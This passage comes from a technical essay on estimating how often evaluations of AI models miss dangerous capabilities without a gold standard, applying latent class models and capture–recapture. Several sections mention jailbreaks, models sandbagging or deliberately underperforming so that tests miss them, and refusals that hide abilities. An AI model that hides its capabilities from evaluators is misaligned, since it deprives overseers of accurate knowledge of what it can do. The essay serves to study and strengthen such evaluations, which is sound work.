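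Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". It is slow here, since w for D is still only about 0.96 after a hundred rounds. Whether it finds the best fit depends on the starting point. No round can make the observed results less probable, but the search can settle on a local maximum, as *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) notes in an application where the raters are AI models. An error rate that reaches exactly zero also stays there. Once Y's sensitivity is 1, any case that Y rejects gets a probability of zero, so no later round can find a miss by Y, even though six cases are far too few to show that a method never misses anything.

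The algorithm also returns an answer even when the data do not determine a unique one. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, had two language models sort 35,361 code comments into six kinds of programming task and merged the labels with the Dawid–Skene algorithm. With two raters and six categories, there are 65 unknowns but only 35 free frequencies to estimate them from. Al Mujahid and colleagues were more interested in the labels than in the error rates, but where the two models disagree, the merged label depends on those error rates, which the models' agreement alone cannot determine.

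### What prior beliefs add

Many researchers now fit these models using Bayesian methods. They start with a prior distribution for each unknown, which describes how plausible each value was before the study, and combine it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The software usually draws thousands of sets of values from the posterior, and the range spanned by the middle 95% of the draws for each unknown is its 95% credible interval.

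A prior for a sensitivity acts like a set of imaginary earlier cases. By default, the software that Pullin and colleagues wrote adds the equivalent of eight cases, of which the method got 60% right. If a method then finds four of six cases known to have the capability, its estimated sensitivity is (4.8 + 4) / (8 + 6) = 0.63, compared with 0.67 from the data alone. If it found 400 of 600, the prior would hardly change the estimate. The prior also keeps estimates from reaching 1. Even if we knew that A, B, C and D all had the capability, method Y's four successes would give it an estimated sensitivity of 0.73.

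But more data reduce the prior's influence only if the data identify the answer. In the earlier example with two methods, false-negative rates of 40% and zero for method 1 led to the same results. An evaluator who starts out considering the 40% rate three times as plausible as zero will still do so after a million cases. The software will still report an estimate and an interval, and the interval may be narrow if the prior was. The evaluator can check how much the estimate depends on the prior by rerunning the analysis with a different one.

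Estimates depend heavily on the priors when tests are alike. *Diagnostic sensitivity of formalin-fixed faecal microscopy for the detection of soil-transmitted helminths* compares three ways of detecting intestinal worm eggs under a microscope. Because the methods are similar, the model lets the errors of each pair be correlated, which raises the number of unknowns to 13. Three tests still supply only seven free frequencies, so the researchers need outside information on at least six of the unknowns.

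Small samples can make estimates unstable or imprecise even when the model is identified. Hemati, Meletis and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, used four tests for a chronic gut infection on 54 goats and 73 sheep. Some combinations of results never occurred, and the estimates were unstable with uniform priors, which treat all values as equally plausible, so the team used informative priors for the specificities. The best test for sheep had an estimated sensitivity of 0.68, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.95.

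A Bayesian model can also produce very precise numbers from very little data. *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* (Pereira, Louzada and colleagues, 2012) reported a false-negative rate of 0.0002% for a combination of two Chagas disease tests, using data from 90 blood donors. Even if all 90 donors had been infected and the pair had missed none, a direct count would have been compatible with a false-negative rate of up to 4%. The extra precision must come from the model's assumptions, which include conditional independence.

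STARD-BLCM, epidemiologists' reporting standard for such studies, extends an older checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy to Bayesian latent class models. Three reviewers graded studies against it for *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis*. Hemati and colleagues followed it in reporting their work. They define the hidden state as an infection that has lasted long enough to produce detectable antibodies and bacteria in the faeces, and they say which priors they tried and dropped. If AI evaluators disclosed the same kind of information, a regulator could see how much of a reported false-negative rate came from the results and how much from the evaluators' expectations.

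### How many cases are enough?

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 leading AI models for one dangerous capability, six of them have it, and the method finds four of those six. Even if the evaluator knew which six had it, the exact 95% interval for the sensitivity would run from 0.22 to 0.96. At a sensitivity of 0.22, the method would find four or more of the six only 2.5% of the time, and at 0.96, it would find four or fewer equally rarely. The corresponding interval for the false-negative rate is 4% to 78%.

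Medical researchers plan for much larger numbers. *Sensitivity, Specificity and Predictive Values of Molecular and Serological Tests for COVID-19* aimed for an interval 10 percentage points wide around a sensitivity of 95%, which required 94 infected patients. The researchers expected about a quarter of patients to be infected, so they needed 376 in total.

That calculation is for patients whose true state is known. If it is unknown, and three conditionally independent tests have to reveal it, the variance of the first test's estimated sensitivity in a large sample is 1/N times

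Se₁(1 − Se₁)/π × (1 + Se₂(1 − Se₂)/J₂²) × (1 + Se₃(1 − Se₃)/J₃²)

\+ (1 − π)/π² × (Sp₁(1 − Sp₁) + J₁²) × Sp₂(1 − Sp₂)/J₂² × Sp₃(1 − Sp₃)/J₃²

where J is Youden's index, as before. If the truth were known, only the factor Se₁(1 − Se₁)/π would remain. The rest is the price of not knowing it. When false alarms are rare, the formula has a simple interpretation: the evaluator learns about method 1 mainly from the cases that methods 2 and 3 both find, because those almost certainly have the capability. The less sensitive the other methods are, the fewer such cases there will be.

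This table shows how many cases the evaluator would need to estimate method 1's sensitivity in the three-method example to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. In the lower rows, the capability is rarer but the error rates are the same.

| Prevalence | Cases needed if the truth is known | Cases needed if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 310 | 650 |
| 0.05 | 1,800 | 4,800 |
| 0.01 | 9,200 | 47,000 |

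Lacking a gold standard roughly doubles the number of cases needed at a prevalence of 0.3 and multiplies it by five at 0.01, because false alarms make up a larger share of the positives at the lower prevalence. With 20 cases at a prevalence of 0.3, the standard error would be about 0.29, so the interval would cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

For the three readers of chest X-rays, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.07 for each reader's false-negative rate, whereas Walter and Irwig printed figures from 0.112 to 0.171. A direct count supports the smaller value. Readers 1 and 3 both saw thickening in 53 men, nearly all of whom must have had it if the model is right. Reader 2 saw it in 34 of the 53, a share with a standard error of 0.066. If the readers erred independently, the interval for reader 2's false-negative rate is therefore about 22% to 49%, rather than the 2% to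 69% that the printed figure implies.

Simulations for real trials have pointed to similarly large sample sizes. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* plans a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, using Hui and Walter's two-population design. It finds that 50,000 samples would allow a sensitivity of 70% to be estimated to within about five percentage points. *Latent Class Analysis*, a simulation study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, found that all three models it tried fitted poorly at low prevalence. It recommends that studies able to recruit only about 250 people establish the true state of at least 50 of them.

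There are too few leading AI models to provide hundreds of cases if each model counts as one. An evaluator can get more cases by pairing each model with many tasks, or by including older and smaller models, but ten tasks given to one model are less informative than ten unrelated patients. The Dawid–Skene algorithm also requires more estimates than a simple average. *AGORA* (2026), which combines the scores of AI judges, includes the error from estimating the error tables on a limited number of items in the algorithm's total error.

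### Trials on classifiers with known labels

Researchers can check these methods on problems with known answers by hiding the labels, estimating the error rates, and comparing the estimates with the true rates. Slote and Lee (2024) did this early on in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, using Hui and Walter's design with classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new ones) in place of diagnostic tests.

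Slote and Lee's first dataset describes 569 breast tumours, 212 of them malignant. They trained two classifiers on different columns of the data, hoping to make the errors independent, and kept 369 tumours for the test. The data came from only one population, so they split it in two by clustering tumours with similar features. The second dataset is from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The two populations were men and women, with 6,513 people in the test. Slote and Lee fitted the model with uniform priors. They write α for the false-positive rate and β for the false-negative rate, which is the relevant one here.

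| Data and classifier | Estimated false-negative rate | 95% interval | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, support vector classifier | 0.453 | 0.357–0.547 | 0.451 |
| Tumours, random forest | 0.310 | 0.198–0.425 | 0.211 |
| Income, logistic regression | 0.392 | 0.353–0.428 | 0.554 |
| Income, random forest | 0.207 | 0.165–0.247 | 0.477 |

The tumour results look good, and the first is almost exact. In the income data, the method estimated the random forest's false-negative rate at less than half its true value, which fell outside the narrow interval. The estimated false-positive rates were between a tenth and a seventh of their true values. None of the four intervals for income contained the true error rate, although Slote and Lee say in their overview that the intervals for both datasets contained the true values.

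One problem, which their published counts show, was that the classifiers' error rates differed between men and women. If the logistic regression's overall error rates had applied to women, it would have classed about 10% of them as high earners, but it classed under 6%. For the random forest, the figures are 14% and 7%. Dividing people by sex therefore met Hui and Walter's first assumption but broke the second. The two classifiers may also have missed many of the same high earners, even though they used different columns.

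The tumour groups fail the same check. If the random forest's error rates in the second group had matched its overall rates, it would have classified about 22 tumours there as malignant, but it classified 10. The estimated prevalences were also far from the true values, at 82% instead of 63.5% in the first group and 3.5% instead of 12.2% in the second. The nearly perfect match for the support vector classifier was probably partly luck.

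In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) used 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples to estimate the accuracy of sets of classifiers for medical records, online comments, molecules and text. Their method uses the classifiers' numerical scores instead of yes-or-no results, and on the yes-or-no tasks its accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, one of the methods they compared it with, usually did worse, and on one task, predicting hospital admissions, its error was too large to fit on their chart. Shanmugam and colleagues doubt that the algorithm's independence assumption suits classifiers built for the same job, since their predictions are likely to be correlated. Accuracy is also easier to estimate than a false-negative rate, because every case contributes to it, not just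 the positive ones.

The largest of these trials used language models as judges. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models ten times per item whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with the reference answer. The seven models, three prompts and two sets of questions made 42 settings, and human labels were treated as the truth. A latent class model that treated the ten ratings as independent underestimated the total error rate (false positives plus false negatives) in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the false-negative rate contained the true value in only 5 of them.

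This happened because each model tended to give the same verdict every time, right or wrong. On the easier set of questions, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Because the verdicts were nearly unanimous, the independence model estimated that the judges hardly ever erred. Simulations showed that more ratings per item would not have removed the bias.

Zhang and Martinez then added one parameter for the correlation between ratings of the same item, which takes at least five ratings per item to estimate reliably. The intervals for the false-negative rate now contained the true value in 35 of the 42 settings. In the other seven, the judge was no better than chance, so the assumption that rules out the mirror-image solution was false. Coverage improved, but the intervals became wider. On the easier questions, the average width of the intervals for the false-positive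 rate rose from 0.04 to 0.53.

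## What would play the part of patients, tests and populations for AI models?

Slote and Lee classified tumours and census records, and Zhang and Martinez had models grade answers to reasoning questions, so they had plenty of cases. Cases are harder to find when the question is what an AI model can do.

The most natural equivalent of a patient is a whole model, tested for one capability such as finding security flaws, but there are too few models. The three-method example needed about 650 cases, while AISI used 11 leading models in one analysis of cyber tasks and 20 in another, of tasks from the evaluation organisation METR.

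Successive versions of one model don't add much as extra patients, because testing them is a bit like testing one patient in different years. Developers often build a new version on the same base model or on similar data, so it tends to inherit both the old version's abilities and the behaviors that hid them, such as refusing to write exploits.

Pairing each model with several capabilities, say in hacking, chemistry and fraud, gives more cases, but it is like pooling patients with different diseases. The estimated sensitivity would be an average over the capabilities, so it could seem acceptable for a method that finds nearly every hacking capability but hardly any in chemistry.

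An evaluator can get the most cases by pairing models with individual tasks, since 20 models and 50 tasks make 1,000 pairs, but these pairs are related. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction from survey sampling. If cases come in clusters of m, and results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 tasks per model and a ρ of only 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the 1,000 pairs give about as much information as 170 independent cases. This is a rough guide, because an error rate is not a simple average and the models also share tasks.

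Tasks form clusters too. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems in 18.8% of the simulations. Grouping the tasks by repository reduced this to 3.5%.

A false-negative rate for tasks does not translate directly into one for models. Suppose a method misses 40% of the tasks that models can do, and a regulator wants to know how often it would miss all ten tasks that a dangerous model can do. If the misses are independent, the answer is about 0.01%. If they all come from something about the model, such as a tendency to refuse, the method misses either all ten or none, and the answer is 40%. Model–task pairs are still the most practical choice if the evaluator analyses related models and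 tasks as clusters.

### Which methods could serve as tests?

A diagnostic test is the same procedure for every patient. "Agent scaffolding" is not yet a test in this sense. Kaur points out that the same model can get a different result if the testers change how they elicit or score its answers, which threat they consider or how they draw the sample. To make it a test, the evaluator has to keep everything the same except the model.

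That includes the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with harmful requests. The study counted its own technique as successful if any of 392 responses succeeded, but judged a rival technique on a single response. A model that complies 1% of the time has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 attempts.

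Evaluators often put more effort into some models than others. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and put less effort into eliciting the rest. The method's sensitivity therefore differs between models. Using the same scaffold for every model does not fully solve this problem, because AISI finds that elicitation methods often transfer poorly across models and tasks.

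The candidate methods have different weaknesses:

- Plain prompting and scaffolding overlap. If the scaffolded run includes the plain prompt among its attempts, it will succeed wherever plain prompting does, so the two results cannot be conditionally independent.
- Fine-tuning can create what it is supposed to reveal. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the full performance of models that were hiding their abilities. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models as well. Whether this counts as a false positive for the capability depends on whether "having" it includes what a little training can bring out.
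- Expert red-teaming produces few results. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last answer, has run one trial, and that an independent repetition requires starting again with a different operator or seed. A campaign's verdict is also usually about a capability as a whole, so it doesn't fit easily into a table of individual tasks.
- Examining a model's internals does not require the model to perform, so this method's misses may have different causes from those of the others. But it might detect that a model has the relevant knowledge without showing that the model can use it, in which case it would be a test for a different condition.

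Here is what a small part of the data might look like, with invented results. Model A2 is the successor of A1. A method returns positive if at least one of five attempts succeeds within a fixed token budget.

| Case | Model | Task | Plain prompting | Scaffolding | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 (2024) | Find a memory error | − | − | + |
| 2 | A1 (2024) | Bypass a login page | − | − | − |
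| 3 | A2 (2025) | Find a memory error | − | + | + |
| 4 | A2 (2025) | Bypass a login page | − | − | + |
| 5 | B1 (2025) | Find a memory error | + | + | + |
| 6 | B1 (2025) | Bypass a login page | − | + | − |

To fit the standard model, the evaluator counts how often each pattern occurs and ignores the other columns. Cases 1 and 4 count as two instances of the same pattern, although they involve two versions of one AI model.

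### Do error rates carry over from one group of models to another?

An evaluator with only two methods would need Hui and Walter's design, in which prevalence differs between two populations but each method's error rates stay the same. Splitting models by size or release date would make prevalence differ, because larger and newer models can do more. But those models may also be easier or harder to test, in which case the error rates could differ too.

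Suppose an evaluator tests equal numbers of cases from weak and strong models. The capability is present in 20% of the weak models' cases and 60% of the strong models' cases. The two methods err independently within each group. Their specificities are 0.95 and 0.90 in both groups, but their sensitivities differ between the groups. The last column shows what Hui and Walter's equations would return.

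| Harder group to test | Method 1: sensitivity (weak, strong) | Method 2: sensitivity (weak, strong) | Method 1: true false-negative rate | Method 1: estimated false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.35, 0.70 | 0.475 | 0.38 |
| Strong models | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.52 |

The estimate is too low in one scenario and too high in the other. When weak models are harder to test, the equations also give a prevalence of 3% among them instead of 20%, because they count most of the hard-to-detect cases as cases without the capability. Both solutions reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, so the evaluator could not detect the error from the data.

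Either scenario could be the more realistic one. A weak model that can only just do a task will succeed less reliably, so an evaluation is more likely to miss the capability. But AISI finds faster progress at the frontier when it uses larger token budgets, which suggests that evaluations with a fixed budget miss more of what the newest models can do.

Research on AI judges supports the worry about unequal error rates. Ameur and colleagues studied a common practice in which evaluators measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once, on a hand-labelled sample, and then use them to correct the scores of every agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps). They proved that with unlimited data the corrected success rate is off by

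B = [θ(s\* − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t\*)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

where θ is the agent's true success rate, s₀ and t₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the labelled sample, and s\* and t\* are the values for this agent. The correction works only if the two terms in the square brackets add up to zero. For example, take an agent that succeeds half the time and a judge whose specificity is always 0.9. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.85 on the labelled sample but 0.45 for this agent, the corrected success rate is 23% instead of 50%.

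This can happen even when the judge favours no agent, as long as its errors depend on features of the runs, such as length, that differ between agents. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web-browsing runs in which three judges had sensitivities of 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of the runs and 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest. They caution that length alone may not explain the drop. In their own partly simulated benchmark of four agents, the usual correction never recovered the true ranking in 250 attempts.

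A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still distort the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each system, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, which implies that the judge misses 24% of the successful attacks against the first system and 10% of those against the second.

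Grouping models by developer could fail for both reasons. Leading developers' models often have similar abilities, so prevalence may hardly differ between groups. Their response styles may also affect graders differently. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models.

Using three methods on one population removes the need for a second population, but each method's error rates must still be constant across the population. If every method does worse on weak models, the methods will tend to miss the same cases, which breaks conditional independence. An evaluator can reduce this problem by analysing each group of similar models and tasks separately, but this requires more data. Ameur and colleagues sorted runs into 48 types by length, kind of task and use of tools. With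 600 labelled runs, only 21% of the target runs belonged to types with enough labels, and even 4,800 labelled runs raised this to about 80%.

### Graded capabilities in two classes

A model's capability usually comes in degrees, unlike a virus, which a patient either carries or does not. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each tenfold increase in the computing power available to seven models improved their performance by roughly as much as the last, with no sign of a plateau. Whether a model counts as having the capability therefore depends on how much computing power the evaluator lets it use.

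The definition of a capability therefore has to include a budget and a level of reliability. For example, AISI reports the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. If the definition also fixes the scaffold, an evaluator can measure the capability fairly directly by running the task many times, and the remaining misses come mostly from chance and grading errors. But an attacker may have more money or better scaffolding than the evaluator. A definition that covers this attacker has to include what the model could do with the attacker's resources. The evaluator can't observe that directly, so the capability is again a hidden state.

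Even with a good definition, a two-class model treats all the cases above the threshold as alike. *AGORA* analyses what happens when the Dawid–Skene algorithm sorts items into classes although their underlying quality is continuous. Its accuracy, measured as the squared correlation between its scores and the true quality, then generally levels off below the best achievable value, however many items the judges rate. The alternative is a graded-response model. For yes-or-no results, this makes the probability of a positive

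1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − β)))

where θ is the case's position on a continuous scale of quality or capability, α is how sharply the method responds to it, and β reflects how hard the method is to pass. A method then has no single sensitivity. It has a curve, and its false-negative rate depends on how many cases lie just above the threshold.

*AGORA*'s experiments suggest that the practical loss is small when the aim is to rank items. On 1,600 news summaries, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.568, compared with 0.561 for Dawid–Skene. The loss can be far larger when the aim is to estimate error rates. Suppose three equally good methods are applied to 1,000 cases with different degrees of a capability, and the methods err independently among cases with the same degree.

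| Degree of capability | Cases | Chance that each method returns positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.05 |
| Modest | 250 | 0.35 |
| Strong | 250 | 0.90 |

The exact solution for three tests gives a prevalence of 32% and a false-negative rate of 15% for each method. If a modest capability is enough to be dangerous, the true prevalence is 50% and each method misses 37.5% of the dangerous cases. If only a strong capability counts as dangerous, the true prevalence is 25% and each method misses 10%. The estimate matches neither definition because the equations divide the cases in whatever way best explains the agreement between the methods, without using the evaluator's threshold.

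### A model in which sensitivity depends on danger

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) gave an early formal treatment of this problem in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place AI systems on a single scale of danger, y, and let r(y) be the rate at which tests detect danger at level y. In their model, tests never raise false alarms, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects.

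Suppose a system's true level is yₜ, which is above a threshold y\* that matters for policy. The evaluator misses the crossing only if the tests fail at every level between y\* and yₜ. Dividing that range into small steps and multiplying the chances of a miss at each step gives

P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

where the integral runs from y\* to yₜ. If the rate is a constant k, this is exp(−k(yₜ − y\*)). With a threshold of 5 and a rate of 0.5, the tests miss 61% of systems at level 6 but only 14% of systems at level 9. The same tests therefore have a sensitivity of 0.39 for one group of systems and 0.86 for the other, which is just the situation that Hui and Walter's design cannot handle.

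Bova and colleagues use the model to show the effect of testing that lags behind. In one illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. Consistent testing at a modest rate leaves a chance of just under 0.1 of never detecting the crossing. If the testing rate drops to 0.1 for danger levels above 6, perhaps because nobody has built harder tests, the chance of never detecting it rises to 0.4. Testing four times as intensively below level 6 lowers that chance only to about 0.1.

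Multiplying the chances assumes that a model's chance of passing an easier test doesn't depend on whether it failed the harder ones. A model that was deliberately underperforming would break this assumption, since it might fail all the tests for the same reason. The detection rates are also invented. Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, and concluded that it was hard to infer the rates from them. They add that false positives occur in practice and that false-negative rates may rise or fall as models improve. Their model takes the detection rates as given and calculates how often evaluations would miss a dangerous system, whereas a latent class analysis would try to estimate such rates from the results.

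### Has anyone tried this on dangerous capabilities?

No published study appears to have fitted a latent class model to dangerous-capability evaluations. The nearest applications, including Slote and Lee's, estimate the errors of classifiers or judges, so their cases are pieces of data rather than model capabilities.

Some related work would be useful to anyone who tried. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) deals with data labelled by several imperfect AI systems. It suggests that researchers with four or more sources of labels compare the final estimates from each set of three. These should be the same if the sources are valid and informative, so a disagreement is a warning. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses disagreements between judges to prove that at least one of them falls short of a required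 standard, though not which one. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies a technique that ecologists use for counting animals to synthetic records of what AI agents did. It uses the overlap between incomplete logs to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them.

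## If a success proves the capability, is the overlap between methods enough?

The technique ecologists use to count animals suits evaluations in which a success is close to proof. If a model writes an exploit for a flaw and the exploit gives it control of the target machine, the model can evidently exploit that flaw. If every positive result were this convincing, two methods would both have a specificity of 1. Only three of the five unknowns would remain, the prevalence and the two sensitivities. Two methods supply three free frequencies, so the evaluator would not need a third method or a second population.

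Ecologists call the technique capture–recapture. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count the marked fish in it. If marked fish are as common in the second batch as in the whole lake, then

m / n₂ = n₁ / N, and therefore N = n₁n₂ / m

where n₁ is the number of fish they marked, n₂ is the size of the second batch, m is the number of marked fish in it, and N is the number of fish in the lake. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate.

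In an AI evaluation, one method does the marking and another does the recapturing. Suppose an evaluator applies methods A and B to the same 200 cases, with these results:

| | B positive | B negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| A negative | 6 | 154 | 160 |

The estimate is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 cases with the capability. At least one method found 46 of them, so both missed 4, which are somewhere among the 154. A found 40 of the 50 and B found 30, so their false-negative rates are 0.2 and 0.4.

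We can get the same miss rates without estimating the total by checking each method against the other's successes. B's 30 successes are all cases that have the capability, and A missed 6 of them, or 20%. A's 40 successes also have the capability, and B missed 16 of them, or 40%. This calculation is valid if A does as well on the capable cases that B missed as on those that B found, which is again the assumption of conditional independence.

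Even then, the rates are rough, with exact 95% intervals of 8% to 39% for A and 25% to 57% for B. The estimate of the total is least stable when the overlap is small. If each method finds 10 cases and they share two, the estimate is 50. If they share one, it is 100, and if they share none, the formula divides by zero. A common correction, Chapman's estimator, is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 39, 60 and 120 for overlaps of two, one and zero. *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap* warns that the standard variance formulas for this estimator often perform poorly in small samples.

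### Bugs that nobody found

Software engineers have used capture–recapture for decades to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the two-tester version to Basin in 1973. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), researchers began applying capture–recapture to formal inspections in 1992. Those researchers had no true defect count to compare with, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

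Briand and colleagues could check the estimates because they used requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, which software professionals at NASA had read separately. The researchers grouped these readers into many small virtual teams and applied six estimators to each team's finds. The estimators tended to underestimate the number of defects. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough, and some of the underestimates were large. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults because software development does not fully meet the method's assumptions.

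One reason is that some defects are easier to spot than others, and the same would be true of capabilities. Suppose 50 cases have the capability, 25 of them easy to detect and 25 hard. Each of two methods finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the methods err independently within each group. Each method then finds 25 cases on average, and they share 20.5, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 30 instead of 50, and a false-negative rate for each method of 18% instead of 50%.

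Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but it also needs a reasonable number of inspectors. They note that inspectors who specialise in different types of defect will share fewer finds, which pushes the estimate up instead of down. Two AI evaluation methods could likewise tend to find different cases, but most of the reasons given so far for expecting dependence, such as refusals and difficult tasks, would make methods miss the same cases.

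### How much difference does dependence make?

The odds ratio is a convenient measure of how far two methods are from independence. In the 200-case example, among the cases that A found, the odds that B also found them are 24 to 16. Among the capable cases that A missed, the odds are 6 to x, where x is the unknown number that both missed. The odds ratio is the first of these divided by the second:

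24x / (16 × 6) = x / 4

If the methods are independent, the odds ratio is 1 and x, the number of cases both missed, is 4. If the odds ratio is 5, x is 20. The total then rises to 66, A's false-negative rate becomes 1 − 40/66 = 0.39, and B's becomes 0.55.

| Odds ratio | Cases that both miss | A's false-negative rate | B's false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
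| 2 | 8 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 38.5 | 154 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Every row fits the observed results perfectly, including the last, in which all 200 cases have the capability. An odds ratio of 5 isn't extreme. It is about 21 in the example with easy and hard cases, where the only link between the methods is that the same cases are hard for both.

An evaluator can publish a table like this instead of a single estimate. Chen, in *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis for Two-Stream Capture-Recapture in Epidemiological Surveillance*, does something similar for disease surveillance, trying a range of values for the parameters that the data cannot identify. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) derives the set of possible totals from limits on the odds ratio. If the evaluator were sure that the ratio lay between 1 and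 5, A's false-negative rate would lie between 0.20 and 0.39, before allowing for sampling error, but the upper limit is hard to justify.

A third method, C, helps only partly. Since C's successes also prove the capability, the evaluator can calculate the odds ratio between A and B among the cases that C found. The usual model for three lists assumes that the ratio is the same among the capable cases that C missed. The data cannot test that assumption because it concerns cases that no method found. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) makes the general point that models that fit the data equally well can imply arbitrarily different totals. It advises researchers to publish no estimate if they cannot justify an assumption for their particular data.

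Experiments with known totals show that an estimate based on overlap can be badly wrong. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* describes a study in which software replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while the relays carrying two of the logs went down together and restarted. The 95% interval estimated from the overlap of those two logs contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs, after technical faults had ruled out another 23. When the same logs were compared with a record of the system's final state, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277. The final state misses different actions, the ones that the agent later undid or overwrote.

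But this advantage is fragile. When the logs in a simulation lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show, only 19% of the intervals contained the true number. The intervals were hardly wider than before, so a reader of the output would have had no warning.

This suggests choosing evaluation methods that fail for different reasons, but that is harder for AI capabilities. Scaffolding and expert prompting both need the model to perform the task, so both miss the capability if the model refuses. Examining the model's internals avoids that problem, but a positive result is weaker evidence of the capability. The methods most likely to err independently are therefore often the ones for which a specificity of 1 is hardest to defend.

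There is also direct evidence that AI systems find the same things more often than chance would predict. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to search 20 software repositories containing 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and compared nine of those runs with other models' results. The other models found only 5% of the bugs that all nine runs had missed, but 87% of the bugs that all nine had found. If the overlap had depended only on the type of bug, the rates would have been between 12% and 17%. The hidden state here is whether the code has a bug, not whether a model has a capability, but the results still illustrate how different models can miss the same cases.

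### A floor that needs no independence

Part of the answer does not depend on the odds ratio. The two methods have found 46 cases with the capability, so the true total is at least 46. A found 40 of them, and any further capable case is one that A missed. Hence A's false-negative rate among these 200 cases is at least

1 − 40/46 = 0.13

and B's is at least 1 − 30/46 = 0.35. The reasoning needs no assumption about how the methods' errors relate to each other or whether some cases are harder than others. Nor does it involve sampling error, as long as the claim is limited to these cases.

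More testing can only raise the floor on each method's miss rate. If a third method finds 6 new cases, the total is at least 52, and the floors rise to 23% for A and 42% for B. Overlap data cannot provide a useful ceiling, because both methods could have missed the capability in any number of the remaining cases. The only ceiling in the example comes from the size of the sample. If all 154 remaining cases have the capability, A misses 80% and B misses 85%. Adding more cases in which both methods fail would push these ceilings closer to 100%.

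The floor can show that a routine evaluation is inadequate, but not that the best available one is adequate. A method that finds everything the others find has a floor of zero, no matter how many capabilities they all miss.

The bug-finding results are a real example. When Paina and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a plain prompt to audit a whole repository, it found 0.9% of the known bugs. It found 7.6% when it reviewed small groups of files in separate sessions, with background on the project, and 17.3% when it also used its highest reasoning effort. The plain prompt therefore missed at least 88% of the known bugs that this model can find, judging by the better setup, and about 95% judging by the better setup with more reasoning. The true miss rate could be higher, because the model might find some of the remaining bugs with a still better setup.

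### Running the same method again

The easiest second method is to run the first one again. If a capable model succeeds in a fraction p of its runs, k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so more runs should be more likely to reveal a capability that appears only occasionally.

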